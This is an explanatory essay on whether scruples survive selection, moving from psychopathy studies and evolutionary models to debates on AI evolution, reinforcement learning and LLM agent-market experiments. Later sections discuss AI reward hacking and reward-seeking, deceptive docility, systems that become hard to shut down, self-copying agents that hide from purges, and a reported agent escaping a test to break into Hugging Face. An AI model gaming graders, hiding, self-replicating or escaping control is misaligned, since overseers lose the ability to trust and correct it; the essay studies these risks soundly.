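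Mimicry need not eliminate honesty, because people can check whether a partner is honest. Suppose an agent can give up 0.5 of its payoff to investigate and reliably find an honest partner. An honest agent that investigates gets 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. One that doesn't gets 3*h* − 1 on average, where *h* is the honest share of the population. Honest agents therefore do better by investigating when *h* is below five sixths. Cheats are then left with each other and get nothing, so honesty spreads. Above five sixths, nobody bothers to check, and cheats get 1 more than honest agents, so cheating spreads. The population settles at about five sixths honest. Frank likewise expected honest and dishonest people to coexist, and psychopaths may be such a dishonest minority. The share of cheats would fall if checking took less effort and rise if cheats got better at faking honesty.

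A very intelligent agent might seem to have no use for a conscience. People overvalue what they can have now and underestimate the chance of getting caught. One function of guilt is to help offset these errors by making people feel bad about a theft before they commit it. An agent that could correctly work out the consequences of every theft would not need this help.

Better calculation doesn't solve the commitment problem, however. The shop owner turned the calculating candidate down because she could predict that he would steal, not because he calculated badly. A perfect calculator would know that she would turn him down for the same reason.

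The calculator could solve the problem without a conscience by handing over a deposit worth more than 1, which it would lose if it stole. Selection should therefore favour scruples less where deposits, courts or reliable monitoring are available. Without them, the calculator would have to change itself into an agent that won't steal, as Gauthier recommended. An agent that can rewrite its own motives may be able to do this more easily than a person can, but it may also be able to undo the change as soon as it has the job, and a partner who knew this would trust it no more than before. The scruple is valuable only if the agent will keep it even when removing it would benefit the agent.

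A calculating agent might prefer to be honest in every ordinary deal but willing to cheat once, for a prize so large that its reputation would no longer matter. If partners can't detect this exception, the agent gets the same offers as one that is always honest, and can still take the prize. A shop owner can leave a banknote on the counter to test whether her manager pockets it, but she can't safely test what he would do with a chance to take the whole company.

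## Do unscrupulous people and groups do better among humans?

People differ widely in how much conscience they have, so we can compare the models with real lives. The least scrupulous people are psychopaths. Ene, Wong and Salali (2022), in *Is it good to be bad?*, describe psychopathy as a mixture of shallow emotions, lack of empathy and remorse, deceit, impulsiveness and chronic antisocial behaviour. Clinicians usually measure it with the Psychopathy Checklist, which gives 0 to 2 points for each of 20 traits. A score of at least 30 out of 40, or 25 in some countries, counts as psychopathy. Ene and colleagues cite estimates that 1–3% of the population and 20–30% of prisoners qualify.

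A psychopath is only a rough approximation of an optimiser without values. The psychopathy checklist covers callousness and manipulation, which might help an optimiser, but also recklessness and irresponsibility, which would not. If psychopaths do badly in life, the reason may be their recklessness rather than their lack of scruples.

### A cheating strategy or a disorder?

In *The Sociobiology of Sociopathy* (1995), the psychologist Linda Mealey argued that selection keeps a small, fixed percentage of people as cheats. This is frequency-dependent selection again, since cheats do well only while they are rare. *Is Psychopathy a Mental Disorder or an Adaptation?* (Pullman, Refaie and colleagues, 2021) says Mealey also described a second kind of psychopath, who turns to cheating when circumstances make it worthwhile rather than being born to it.

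The rival view is that psychopathy is a disorder, in which some part of the mind fails to do what it evolved to do. For example, psychopaths respond weakly to other people's fear and pain, and this may be a fault rather than an adaptation. The rarity of psychopaths doesn't settle the question, because many disorders are rare too. In *The sociopathy of sociobiology* (1995), the geneticist Wim Crusio called Mealey's evolutionary reasoning logically flawed and thought she had read too much into the genetic evidence. He later argued that at least one other hypothesis explained her data equally well.

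Pullman and colleagues used handedness to test whether psychopathy is a disorder or a strategy. Left- and mixed-handedness are more common among people whose early brain development was disturbed, including people with schizophrenia, who differ from healthy people by about 0.24 standard deviations. They combined 16 comparisons, covering 1,818 people, and found no clear link with psychopathy. In community samples the difference was 0.01 standard deviations, which seems to count against a disorder, but the margin of error ran from −0.24 to 0.26, so a difference as large as the one for schizophrenia remains possible. Among offenders, psychopaths were not left-handed less often than the rest, although the strategy view had predicted they would be, since many other offenders have developmental problems.

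Violence within families gives the strategy view some better support. Ene and colleagues describe a study of the case files of 289 violent men, in which those with higher psychopathy scores had attacked people less closely related to them. In *Psychopathy, adaptation, and disorder* (2013), Krupp, Sewall and colleagues, who carried out the study, argue that if psychopathy were a disorder, psychopaths would not spare their relatives in this way. But the pattern could also arise because psychopaths commit more robberies than other offenders, and robbers mostly rob strangers.

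Ene and colleagues raise a more basic problem for Mealey. The standard examples of cheats that selection keeps rare are distinct types, such as the small "sneaker" males of the bluegill sunfish, which mate quickly while larger males invest in growth and parenting. In people, psychopathic traits vary by degrees across the whole population, and genes account for only 40–60% of the variation. *Propensity to Punish in High Psychopathy may Promote Cooperation* (2026) suggests that a rare strategy doesn't require a rare type of person, because psychopathic acts may stay rare in a population that mostly cooperates.

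### Children and survival

If frequency-dependent selection has brought psychopathy to a stable level, psychopaths should leave about as many descendants as other people.

The evidence on number of children is mixed. Međedović and Hromatko (2025), in *Adaptiveness of dark personalities*, surveyed 690 Croatians aged 21 to 66 and found almost no correlation (−0.01) between psychopathy and number of children. After adjusting for age, sex, education, economic status, size of settlement and three other unpleasant traits, they found that each extra point on a five-point psychopathy scale went with about 19% more children, while each extra point of sadism went with about 16% fewer.

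Adjusting for age makes sense, because many younger respondents will have more children later. Adjusting for sadism is harder to justify, because people who score high on psychopathy tend to score high on sadism too, and selection acts on the whole person rather than on each trait separately. The scale also had only seven questions, which people answered about themselves.

Other studies have conflicting results. *Psychopathic men have more children, study finds* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2023) describes a community study in which psychopathy was associated with having more children among men but not among women. *New psychology research reveals differences in fertility outcomes linked to Dark Tetrad* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024) summarises Međedović's study of prisoners, in which psychopathy was associated with having fewer children, apparently because of the prisoners' criminal careers. The number of children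 is also an incomplete measure of fitness. Parents with high psychopathy scores invest less in their children, although Ene and colleagues point out that the other parent may compensate.

Psychopathic offenders also die young. In *Psychopathy and Mortality* (2017), Vaurio, Repo-Tiihonen and colleagues followed 278 Finnish men for an average of 19 years after forensic psychiatric examinations. Of the 100 who scored at least 25 on the psychopathy checklist, 44 died, compared with about 9 expected from the death rate for Finnish men of the same age. Of the other 178, 73 died, compared with an expected 23. Psychopathic offenders therefore died at nearly five times the normal rate, and the others at about three times. Unnatural causes, including accidents, suicide, homicide and poisoning, accounted for 65% of deaths among the psychopaths and 43% among the others.

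These figures probably exaggerate the loss of fitness. The psychopathic men were 38 on average, so many may already have had children. The sample also excludes psychopaths who are careful enough to avoid arrest, who most resemble a values-free optimiser. Vaurio, Lähteenvuo and colleagues (2022), in *Female Psychopathy and Mortality*, found a similar pattern among women, but they had only 16 high scorers, so the difference between those women and other female offenders could easily be due to chance.

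When Ene and colleagues wrote their review, nobody had studied psychopathy in small-scale societies, where people lived for most of the time in which conscience evolved. Ene and colleagues expect psychopaths to do worse there. Mobile hunter-gatherers share food and childcare, know each other's reputations and shun those who don't cooperate, whereas a cheat in a modern city can move on to people who have never heard of him. Among the BaYaka of Congo, people with larger social networks have more children.

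### Careers and money

Psychopathic traits seem to be a mild disadvantage at work overall. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 245 samples totalling 43,907 people and found that those with more psychopathic traits tended to do their jobs worse.

Unscrupulous people may still be slightly better at getting promoted. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Crede, 2019) combined 92 samples and found that people with psychopathic tendencies were a little more likely to become leaders and a little less effective as leaders. Among men, however, these tendencies were weakly associated with both becoming a leader and being an effective one, while women with them were less effective and no more likely to lead. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Landay and Harms suggest that a moderate level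 may work best, because boldness helps a leader make difficult decisions but nastiness frightens employees.

The evidence that psychopaths are common in boardrooms is weaker. Ene and colleagues cite a study of 203 corporate professionals in which 3.9% scored 30 or more on the checklist, compared with about 1% of the general population, but that 3.9% was only eight people. PsyPost reports that the psychologist Hedwig Eisenbarth found lower occupational prestige among people with more psychopathic traits, though these traits explained little of the variation in professional success.

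*Hedge Fund Managers With Psychopathic Tendencies Make for Worse Investors* (Ten Brinke, Kish and Keltner, 2017) compared the personalities of 101 managers with their results over ten years, in a profession that should suit ruthless people if any does. Ten Brinke watched video clips of interviews with the managers and looked for behaviour such as smiling at someone else's misfortune. According to FA Magazine, she knew nothing about their track records at the time, and other raters' scores agreed closely with hers.

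The managers earned an average of 7.27% a year, and Fortune (2017) reports that those high in psychopathy earned 0.88 percentage points less. For an investor, this is a small but real loss, since $100 would grow over ten years to about $186 at the lower rate and about $202 at the average one.

The result doesn't show that the ruthless managers were worse off themselves. Most of the returns go to clients, and a manager who charges high fees can get rich while clients do poorly. The sample was also unusually successful, since HedgeNordic gives the average return for all hedge funds over the period as 4.36%. Ruthlessness might have helped some of these managers get a fund to run, or ruined others who never appeared in the data.

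On this evidence, psychopaths persist but do not do well enough to take over. Mealey's hypothesis predicts this, but a disorder would also persist if new mutations and harsh childhoods kept producing it.

### Altruism and war

A group can be ruthless towards its neighbours even if its members are devoted to each other. Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, simulated how these two traits could have evolved together. Each person in the simulation either pays to help their own group or doesn't, and is either tolerant of outsiders or hostile to them. A commentary quoted on MindBlog (2007) gives the four combinations convenient names:

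| | Tolerant of outsiders | Hostile to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps own group** | philanthropist | warrior |
| **Doesn't help** | trader | bully |

Only warriors fight, because bullies won't risk their lives for the group. Tolerant people gain from peaceful dealings with other groups, and people who don't help their own group avoid the sacrifices of helping. Selection within any group therefore favours traders, who are tolerant and don't help the group, over everyone else.

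The simulated world has 20 groups of 26 adults, and each generation every group meets another. The more hostile people there are, the more likely the meeting is to turn hostile. War then breaks out with a probability equal to the difference between the two groups' shares of warriors, since evenly matched groups avoid fighting. If 70% of one group and 50% of the other are warriors, a hostile meeting leads to war 20% of the time. *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* then gives the stronger group a 60% chance of winning, and otherwise the war is a draw. Either way, 14% of the warriors on both sides die. If the stronger group wins, half of the losing group's survivors also die, and the winners' children take their places.

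Over many thousands of generations, the population spent most of its time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, most people were traders, 4% were warriors and 24% of meetings were hostile. In the warlike state, two-thirds were warriors and three-quarters of meetings were hostile. The population could switch from peace to war in fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. At most times, warriors had fewer children than they would have had as one of the other types. They spread only because groups with many warriors destroyed and replaced groups with few.

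In this model, neither altruism nor hostility could have spread without the other. Philanthropists, who help their own group and leave others in peace, never became common. Most people who were generous to their own group also killed their neighbours, and most peaceful people were selfish.

The result depends on how often prehistoric people fought. In the model's warlike state, war killed 3.6% of the population per generation. Choi and Bowles cite an estimate, from archaeology and studies of recent foragers, of more than three times that, so the result could hold even if the estimate is much too high. But some anthropologists doubt that war was common before people settled down. A 2013 study by Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg classed most killings in 21 mobile forager societies as homicides rather than acts of war. Larger groups or more migration between groups would also weaken the effect,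 because they make groups more alike. Choi and Bowles stress that there is no evidence for the genes in their model, and that upbringing can redirect or override hostility to outsiders.

### Getting away with it

Robin Hanson thinks humans were selected more strongly for getting around scruples than for having them. In a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he accepts that early humans used norms to suppress violence and encourage sharing. But he argues that foragers became intelligent mostly by pretending to serve the whole group while conspiring with allies to get ahead. He sees the same pattern in other cases, such as predators, which evolved bigger brains than their prey, and farming societies, whose cultures evolved mostly through war.

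Hanson gives no data on which foragers had more children, so this is a conjecture. It is also compatible with strong selection for conscience. If a band shuns people it catches breaking the rules, a forager can benefit from wanting to keep the rules or from breaking them undetected, and the same person may do both. Cleverness may have grown mostly through the contest between cheats and the people trying to catch them, even if most people kept most of the rules.

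One reader asked Hanson why psychopaths are so rare if "evil" traits are more adaptive. A likely answer is that Hanson's successful forager has allies, and allies must be able to trust each other, so someone who betrays everybody makes a poor conspirator. The selection Hanson describes would favour people who are loyal to their friends but break the group's rules when they can do it secretly. They have real scruples, but only towards some people. The same is true of Choi and Bowles's warriors, who will die for their own group and kill members of another.

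## Is the development of AI natural selection or breeding?

People choose which AI systems to copy, whereas nobody chose which early humans would leave descendants. If developers select for honesty, AI systems might keep scruples that unguided competition would remove. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that competition will take this choice away from developers.

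### Hendrycks's three premises

Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, that they will be selected through rivalry between companies and between armies, and that such selection favours selfish behaviour. If he is right, the most influential AI systems will be selfish, and any altruistic ones that some developers may build will lose to them.

The premise that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions for evolution by natural selection is the safest. Different customers want different AI agents, which creates variation. New systems resemble old ones, even when a company trains them from scratch, because engineers reuse the designs, data and training environments that worked. Some systems also attract more users and imitators than others.

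Hendrycks illustrates how competition might select among AIs by imagining a company whose AI has produced successful advertisements for a year. Checking its work starts to look like a waste of time, so the company lets it plan whole campaigns, then gives it a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Rivals that keep a person in charge of every decision fall behind. Hendrycks sees a precedent in the history of AI. Engineers could inspect the explicit rules of Deep Blue, the program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but they understand much less about the learned systems that came later. This is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but weaker evidence that they will give up obedience, because customers object much more to a product that ignores their instructions than to one they don't understand.

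The premise about selfishness depends on Hendrycks's unusual definition, which counts behaviour as selfish if it spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whatever the agent intends. Male lions that kill the cubs of rivals are selfish in this sense. An AI that takes over a task and leaves someone unemployed is often selfish in this sense too, and a perfectly honest program could do that. So selection for this kind of selfishness need not work against scruples.

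Hendrycks has two further arguments that bear more directly on scruples. In one, he compares an AI told never to break the law with an AI told not to get caught breaking it. The second may rarely break the law, but it does better whenever breaking the law is useful and unlikely to be detected. This is the handicap claim applied to business. As with the shop owner choosing a manager, the advantage shrinks if customers and partners can tell the two apart.

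The other argument is that a company is more likely to switch off an AI that is easy to remove than one its daily work depends on. After many such decisions, the AIs that survive will tend to be hard to remove, although nobody wanted this and no AI planned it. Unlike the argument about lawbreaking, this one holds even if people make every decision.

### Why cooperation might leave people out

Hendrycks accepts that selection can produce cooperation, but he expects AI systems to cooperate with each other and not with people. Reciprocity would stop protecting people once they had nothing to offer. People cooperate with each other but rarely with ravens, and an AI far more capable than any human might have as little reason to trade with us.

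Kin selection would lead AIs to favour other AIs over people. Hendrycks points out that people are far more closely related to cows than to any AI, and that this has done little to protect cows. He states Hamilton's rule backwards, writing that the ratio of cost to benefit must be greater than relatedness, when it must be smaller. The error doesn't affect his conclusion, because relatedness between a person and a program is about zero. Two exact copies of a program have a relatedness of 1, so selection could favour copies that help each other whenever the benefit is greater than the cost.

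Group selection helps people only if groups that include them do better than groups of AIs alone. Hendrycks doubts that mixed groups would do better for long. He notes that a jury is often wiser than one expert, but not if some of the jurors are toddlers. Competition between groups could also make AIs loyal to each other and hostile to people, as chimpanzees cooperate within their troop and attack other troops.

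These arguments are about a world in which AI systems no longer need people. At present, AI systems need people for almost everything, including being copied. While that lasts, pleasing people may be the best way for an AI to spread.

### Wolves, dogs and pit bulls

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich build their reply on this point. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, which appeared in 2025, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but so does the breeding of spaniels. They borrow a framework from Godfrey-Smith, who treats evolving populations as more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. Some of the differences they draw attention to are these:

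| Dimension | Typical natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Size of changes | mostly small | sometimes a complete redesign |
| Inheritance | from a few parents | also from rivals, whose ideas companies borrow |
| Source of variation | mutation and recombination | often deliberate design |
| Selection | blind | by people with some foresight |

Boudry and Friederich consider the last difference the most important. Breeders have often killed dogs that attacked people, or kept them from reproducing, and many breeds are now meek and obedient. Hendrycks observes that the difference between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that a population evolves under either kind of selection, but the kind greatly affects what the population becomes.

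Breeding does not guarantee safety, since people have bred dogs to fight. Boudry and Friederich accept that an army could breed AI systems for killing, and they would still call such systems domesticated, because people would control their reproduction. Human control of reproduction is a common criterion for domestication, but biologists dispute it. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) point out in *A universally applicable definition for domestication* that domestic species arose from a wider range of interactions than human control. An AI could similarly adapt to life among people without anyone planning it.

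Boudry and Friederich also deny that competition between companies must make products more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid airlines that crash and regulators punish carelessness. After the 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed Pan Am's poor security, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. The comparison is encouraging for AI failures that are obvious and hurt the customer, but less so for an AI that quietly deceives other people for its owner, because the owner may be pleased with it.

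An intelligent AI might also pretend to be docile because it knows what its breeders want. Boudry and Friederich reply that this is close to circular, because an AI would need selfish aims before it had a reason to hide them. But selection can favour a trait that first arose by accident. If training produces even a few systems with hidden aims, and they pass the tests more often than honest systems do, they can spread. Boudry and Friederich are right that nobody has shown this happening gradually over many generations of AI.

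Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case. If AI systems "went feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computers and money, selection could make them selfish and dangerous. Even then, they think that very intelligent systems might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. One dominant system could perhaps do this, but many competing systems might each plan carefully and still be unable to control the overall result, like Hanson's colonists.

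### The exchange of 2026

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the journal PNAS. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Boudry and Friederich draw nearly the same distinction, which can be put more simply as breeding and open selection.

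The disagreement is about how far apart natural selection and breeding are. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that current techniques are moving from breeding towards open selection. One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a coding agent produces modified versions of itself. The system archives the promising versions and picks the next parent from among them. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, an essay that Quillette also published in May 2026, Boudry replies that people still chose the coding tests that largely determine which versions reproduce. He contrasts the Darwin Gödel Machine with Tierra, a much older experiment in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. No human judged them, and parasites evolved, although the programs never left their contained environment.

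*Evolvable AI* also disputes the comparison with farm animals. Farmers breed cattle for milk and sheep for wool, neither of which makes an animal harder to control, whereas developers breed AI systems for intelligence, which is what lets people control other animals. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board. An agent that can write code, send messages and spend money has more ways to resist control, so the chess example is weak evidence that such an agent would stay controllable.

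Researchers also disagree about who counts as a breeder. Anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public. Even if its developer selected for docility, a platform may then select for holding people's attention, and a criminal for getting past filters. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think this looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry compares it to the way thousands of medieval farmers shaped crops without a central plan, and attributes any harm to human intentions rather than blind evolution.

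Boudry's distinction matters more for deciding whom to blame than for deciding whether scruples are a handicap. If swindlers copy whichever AI lies best, lying increases an AI's fitness, and honest systems lose that part of the market just as they would under natural selection. Breeding favours scruples only where the breeder wants them or is accountable to someone who does.

Both sides agree that if people tried and failed to exterminate AI systems that were copying themselves, they would select for the copies that are good at hiding. Suppose one copy in a thousand is good at hiding, and each purge deletes 99% of ordinary copies but only 90% of the good hiders. Each purge then makes the good hiders ten times as common relative to ordinary copies, so after three purges they are about half of the survivors. Widespread use of antibiotics selects for resistant bacteria in the same way. Boudry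 nevertheless expects an endless arms race rather than a catastrophe, because defenders have kept up with computer viruses for decades and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts.

PNAS published a short version of Boudry's criticism along with a response. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that even breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare disasters. If a system passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. At a million tasks a day, that would be about 300 failures a day. The tests are even less informative if the system can recognise them.

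Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which the systems broke into computers to do so. They concede that this ability did not evolve, but it would make open selection possible. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they warn that AI could pass on acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for a lucky mutation.

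In *What Does AI Want?*, his answer to the response, Boudry notes that dog breeders also judged only by appearance and behaviour for thousands of years. He doubts that language models deceive anyone in the biological sense. A moth whose wings imitate something else leaves more offspring if it fools birds, but fooling a user has no effect on a deployed model's future copies.

That is probably true of most single conversations, but not of training, where a response that fools the grader can make similar responses more common.

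### What training breeds

Developers train AI models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. The grader plays the role of breeder, but it selects among ways of behaving within one model rather than among a population of agents.

For some learning rules, the resemblance to evolution is exact. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) recounts Börgers and Sarin's 1997 theorem about Cross learning, a rule under which each reward makes the action that earned it more likely, in proportion to the size of the reward. When the learning steps are very small, this rule follows replicator dynamics, a standard mathematical model of natural selection.

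Suppose a model cheats on a coding task with probability *x*, and otherwise tries to solve it honestly. Cheating earns an average reward of *u* and honest work earns *v*, both between 0 and 1. In Cross learning, a reward moves the probability of the rewarded action towards 1 by a fraction equal to the reward. The probability of cheating therefore rises by *u*(1 − *x*) after an average cheat and falls by *vx* after an average honest attempt. Weighting each change by how often it happens gives an average change of

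*x* × *u*(1 − *x*) − (1 − *x*) × *vx* = *x*(1 − *x*)(*u* − *v*).

In training, cheating spreads if it earns more reward than honest work, whatever the developer intended. If the model cheats 10% of the time, and cheats pass 90% of the time while honest attempts pass 50%, the first training step raises cheating by 3.6 percentage points on average. Smaller steps raise it more slowly. Suppose the grader detects some of the cheats that would have passed and gives them no reward. Cheating then declines only if the grader detects more than four-ninths of them, or about 44%. If there are two ways to cheat, and the grader always detects one but never the other, training removes the first and may spread the second.

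Real training is more complicated. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a quantitative framework for describing which training pressures make a trait more common. They tested it on several models and training methods. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking.

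*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes reward-seeking from reward-hacking. A model hacks its reward when it gets a high score by doing something its designers didn't intend. It seeks reward when it works out what would score well and does that. Like the calculating shop manager, who is honest while the owner is watching, a reward-seeker may solve a problem honestly because it expects the grader to catch cheating. This makes it hard to tell apart from a model that wouldn't cheat anyway.

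Variety in the training tasks might favour such a model. For example, if 1,000 tasks are all of one kind, a habit suited to that kind can earn rewards on all of them, and so can the general strategy of working out what the grader wants. If the tasks are split into 100 kinds of ten each, a habit suited to one kind can earn rewards on only ten tasks, but the general strategy can still earn them on all 1,000. *Physics of RL*, an earlier post about a toy model, made the same prediction. In the toy model, enough variety let reward-seeking win even when it was very rare at the start.

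The evidence from real models is mixed. Højmark and colleagues (2026), at Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader would reward. But vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, a well-documented open model, and did not find it. So reward-seeking doesn't seem to be an inevitable result of this sort of training.

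Honesty can also be a general strategy. OpenAI reports that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved behaviour on dozens of tests. The improvement extended to areas outside the training and persisted when testers tried to undermine it. This is good evidence that developers can breed for something like scruples, at least as far as their tests can detect.

### Machines that order more machines

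A market can also select for traits that its customers don't want. The economists Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes model firms that use AI in production, including the production and promotion of AI itself, in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In their model, machines that distort production in favour of machines can displace those that serve efficient production. Whether competition prevents this depends heavily on how transparent the machines are.

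A simple example, much cruder than their model, shows how this could happen. Suppose firms let their AI systems order their own replacements. For every ten systems due for replacement, an honest type orders ten more of its kind, while a self-promoting type orders 15 and invents uses for the extra five. If the two types start out equally common, the self-promoting type makes up 60% of systems after one round and 88% after five. Every firm would rather own the honest type, but a firm can't choose it without being able to tell the two apart.

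Bankruptcy could correct the problem, since firms with the self-promoting type waste money. But their orders are 50% larger, so they would have to survive each round less than two-thirds as often as their rivals to lose ground. A machine that wastes a few per cent of its owner's profits would probably not reduce survival that much. People appear to be the breeders in this example, because the firms own the machines and pay for every copy, but the machines' advice determines what people breed.

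### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, an AI agent escaped from a supposedly isolated OpenAI test of hacking ability and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brinsa (2026), in *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence*, reports that the agent exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, and that OpenAI had relaxed some of its models' usual restrictions for the test. One reader of Boudry's essay took the intrusion as proof that the boundary between domesticated and feral AI had collapsed.

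However, an escape does not by itself amount to evolution. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest asking of any AI system, "Can this system become a lineage?" They look for five properties: the system can create new instances, pass on things such as memories or tools, vary them, face selection, and act on the outside world. The Hugging Face agent clearly had the last of these, but open selection among agents would also require some agents to leave more copies than others and pass on whatever helped them do so.

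Chassang sees the intrusion as selection among ideas, not among agents. An agent trying to break into a computer can keep the methods that work and drop the rest, even if it never copies itself. Such a search can find a ruthless method without breeding a ruthless agent. The method may still outlast the agent if it ends up in a memory file or the data developers use to train the next model.

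## What happens to honesty and cooperation when AI agents are put under selection?

Hendrycks and Boudry argued mostly from analogies with animals, breeding and business. Since 2024, researchers have tested language models in small versions of the competition they describe, using simulated markets, games and elections. Some researchers delete the agents that do badly and copy those that do well. Others let an agent rewrite its own instructions after it loses, or train a model on whatever succeeded.

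### A market that charged for long answers

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, ran markets of 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents that differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same arithmetic problem, which was to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other. Agents started with 1,000 units of currency, earned 100 for any answer, and went bankrupt if their balance fell below zero. A new agent replaced each bankrupt one, with a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors.

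One market fined agents 500 for each wrong answer, and the share of correct answers rose from 37% to 94%. The other had no fine for mistakes but charged 1 unit for every token (a short chunk of text) written. The average answer shrank from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. Late prompts in the first market included advice such as "Double-check your calculations", while those in the second included lines like "You are a silent calculator".

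Bankruptcy caused this, without any agent planning it. The agents never learned how the market paid them, got no feedback and had no memory, and the model that reworded the prompts didn't know the payment rule either. In the first market, an agent that was right 37% of the time would lose 215 units a round on average and run out of money in the fifth round.

Pilgrim and colleagues also ran populations without selection, replacing two random agents each round with reworded copies of other random agents. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs, this could be chance, but the model may tend to make prompts more elaborate when it rewords them. Rewording may therefore explain part of the improvement in the first market, but it can't explain the decline in the second, where accuracy ended 57 percentage points lower than in the populations without selection.

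### Losing a virtue that nobody penalised

Accuracy fell in the second market because it went together with length, even though the market never penalised accuracy itself. The experimenters had switched off the model's extended thinking, so an agent could work through a long multiplication only by writing out the steps. Across 1,751 agents, the correlation between length and accuracy was 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Biologists call such characteristics correlated traits, and selection on one also changes the other.

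An agent could lose its scruples in the same way. In the donation game, cooperators die out because giving lowers their own payoff, but a trait that does its owner no harm can also disappear if it is correlated with one that does. For example, if customers pay more for short answers, selection for brevity would also favour overconfidence, because admitting doubt takes extra words. This would happen even if every customer would rather hear about the doubts. Some of these links are hard to foresee. Pilgrim and colleagues cite an experiment in which models trained to write insecure code also began to behave badly in other ways.

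A virtue can also spread because it is correlated with a trait that selection favours. If agents that admit doubt tend to be more accurate, a market that fines agents for mistakes will favour those that admit doubt, even if no one rewards them for admitting it.

Customers can also preserve a trait by paying for it. Pilgrim and colleagues didn't run a market that both charged for length and fined mistakes, but their averages allow a rough estimate. A typical agent from the end of the first market wrote 443 tokens and was wrong 6% of the time, so with both charges it would lose 373 units a round. A typical agent from the end of the second market was terser and would lose 510, so selection would favour the more careful agent. But if customers noticed only half of the mistakes, the careful agent would lose 358 and the terse one 285. Careful agents do better only if customers notice more than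 about two-thirds of the mistakes.

### Cooperation over generations

These agents made arithmetic mistakes rather than telling lies, and they did not interact with each other. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, studied agents that interacted. Groups of 12 played a version of the donation game in which the recipient got twice what the donor gave up. No two agents played each other more than once, but donors had information about how recipients had treated others. After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

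Vallinder and Hughes studied groups of AI agents over ten generations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet groups learned to cooperate and developed increasingly elaborate ways to punish free-riders. Gemini 1.5 Flash groups earned less, and GPT-4o groups grew less trusting and earned the least. When agents could give up resources to punish others, only the Claude groups benefited.

In Nowak's model of reputation, cooperation can last when recipients gain twice what donors give up, if donors know the recipient's reputation more than half of the time. These donors always had some information, so all three models had a good opportunity to cooperate, but only one cooperated much. However, the models are now old, and runs of the same model differed considerably. Pilgrim and colleagues also point out that, without a comparison group that faced no selection, the changes might come from the way each model rewrites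 strategies.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) tested four newer models with a method developed by Willis and colleagues. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for a prisoner's dilemma of 1,000 rounds. A simulation then started with 12 players, four with each attitude. It copied high scorers more often than low scorers, with each copy replacing another player, until only one attitude remained.

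Zúñiga Bolívar ran this 500 times for each of 12 combinations of model and prompting style. Cooperative strategies took over most often in ten combinations, and neutral ones in the other two. Aggressive strategies won between 2% and 27% of the runs, less than the 33% or so expected by chance.

Aggression did better when 10% of moves went wrong at random, just as mistakes hurt tit for tat in Axelrod's tournament. With these errors and eight of the 12 players starting out aggressive, aggressive strategies won 52–77% of the runs. But they would have won 67% without any selection, and they did worse than that in nine of the 12 combinations.

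More worryingly, asking the models to criticise and improve their own strategies narrowed the gap between aggressive and cooperative payoffs for all four models. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, aggressive strategies won 23% of runs, up from 2%. Cooperative strategies may therefore be ahead partly because the models are not skilled at writing aggressive ones, and that part of the lead could shrink as the models improve.

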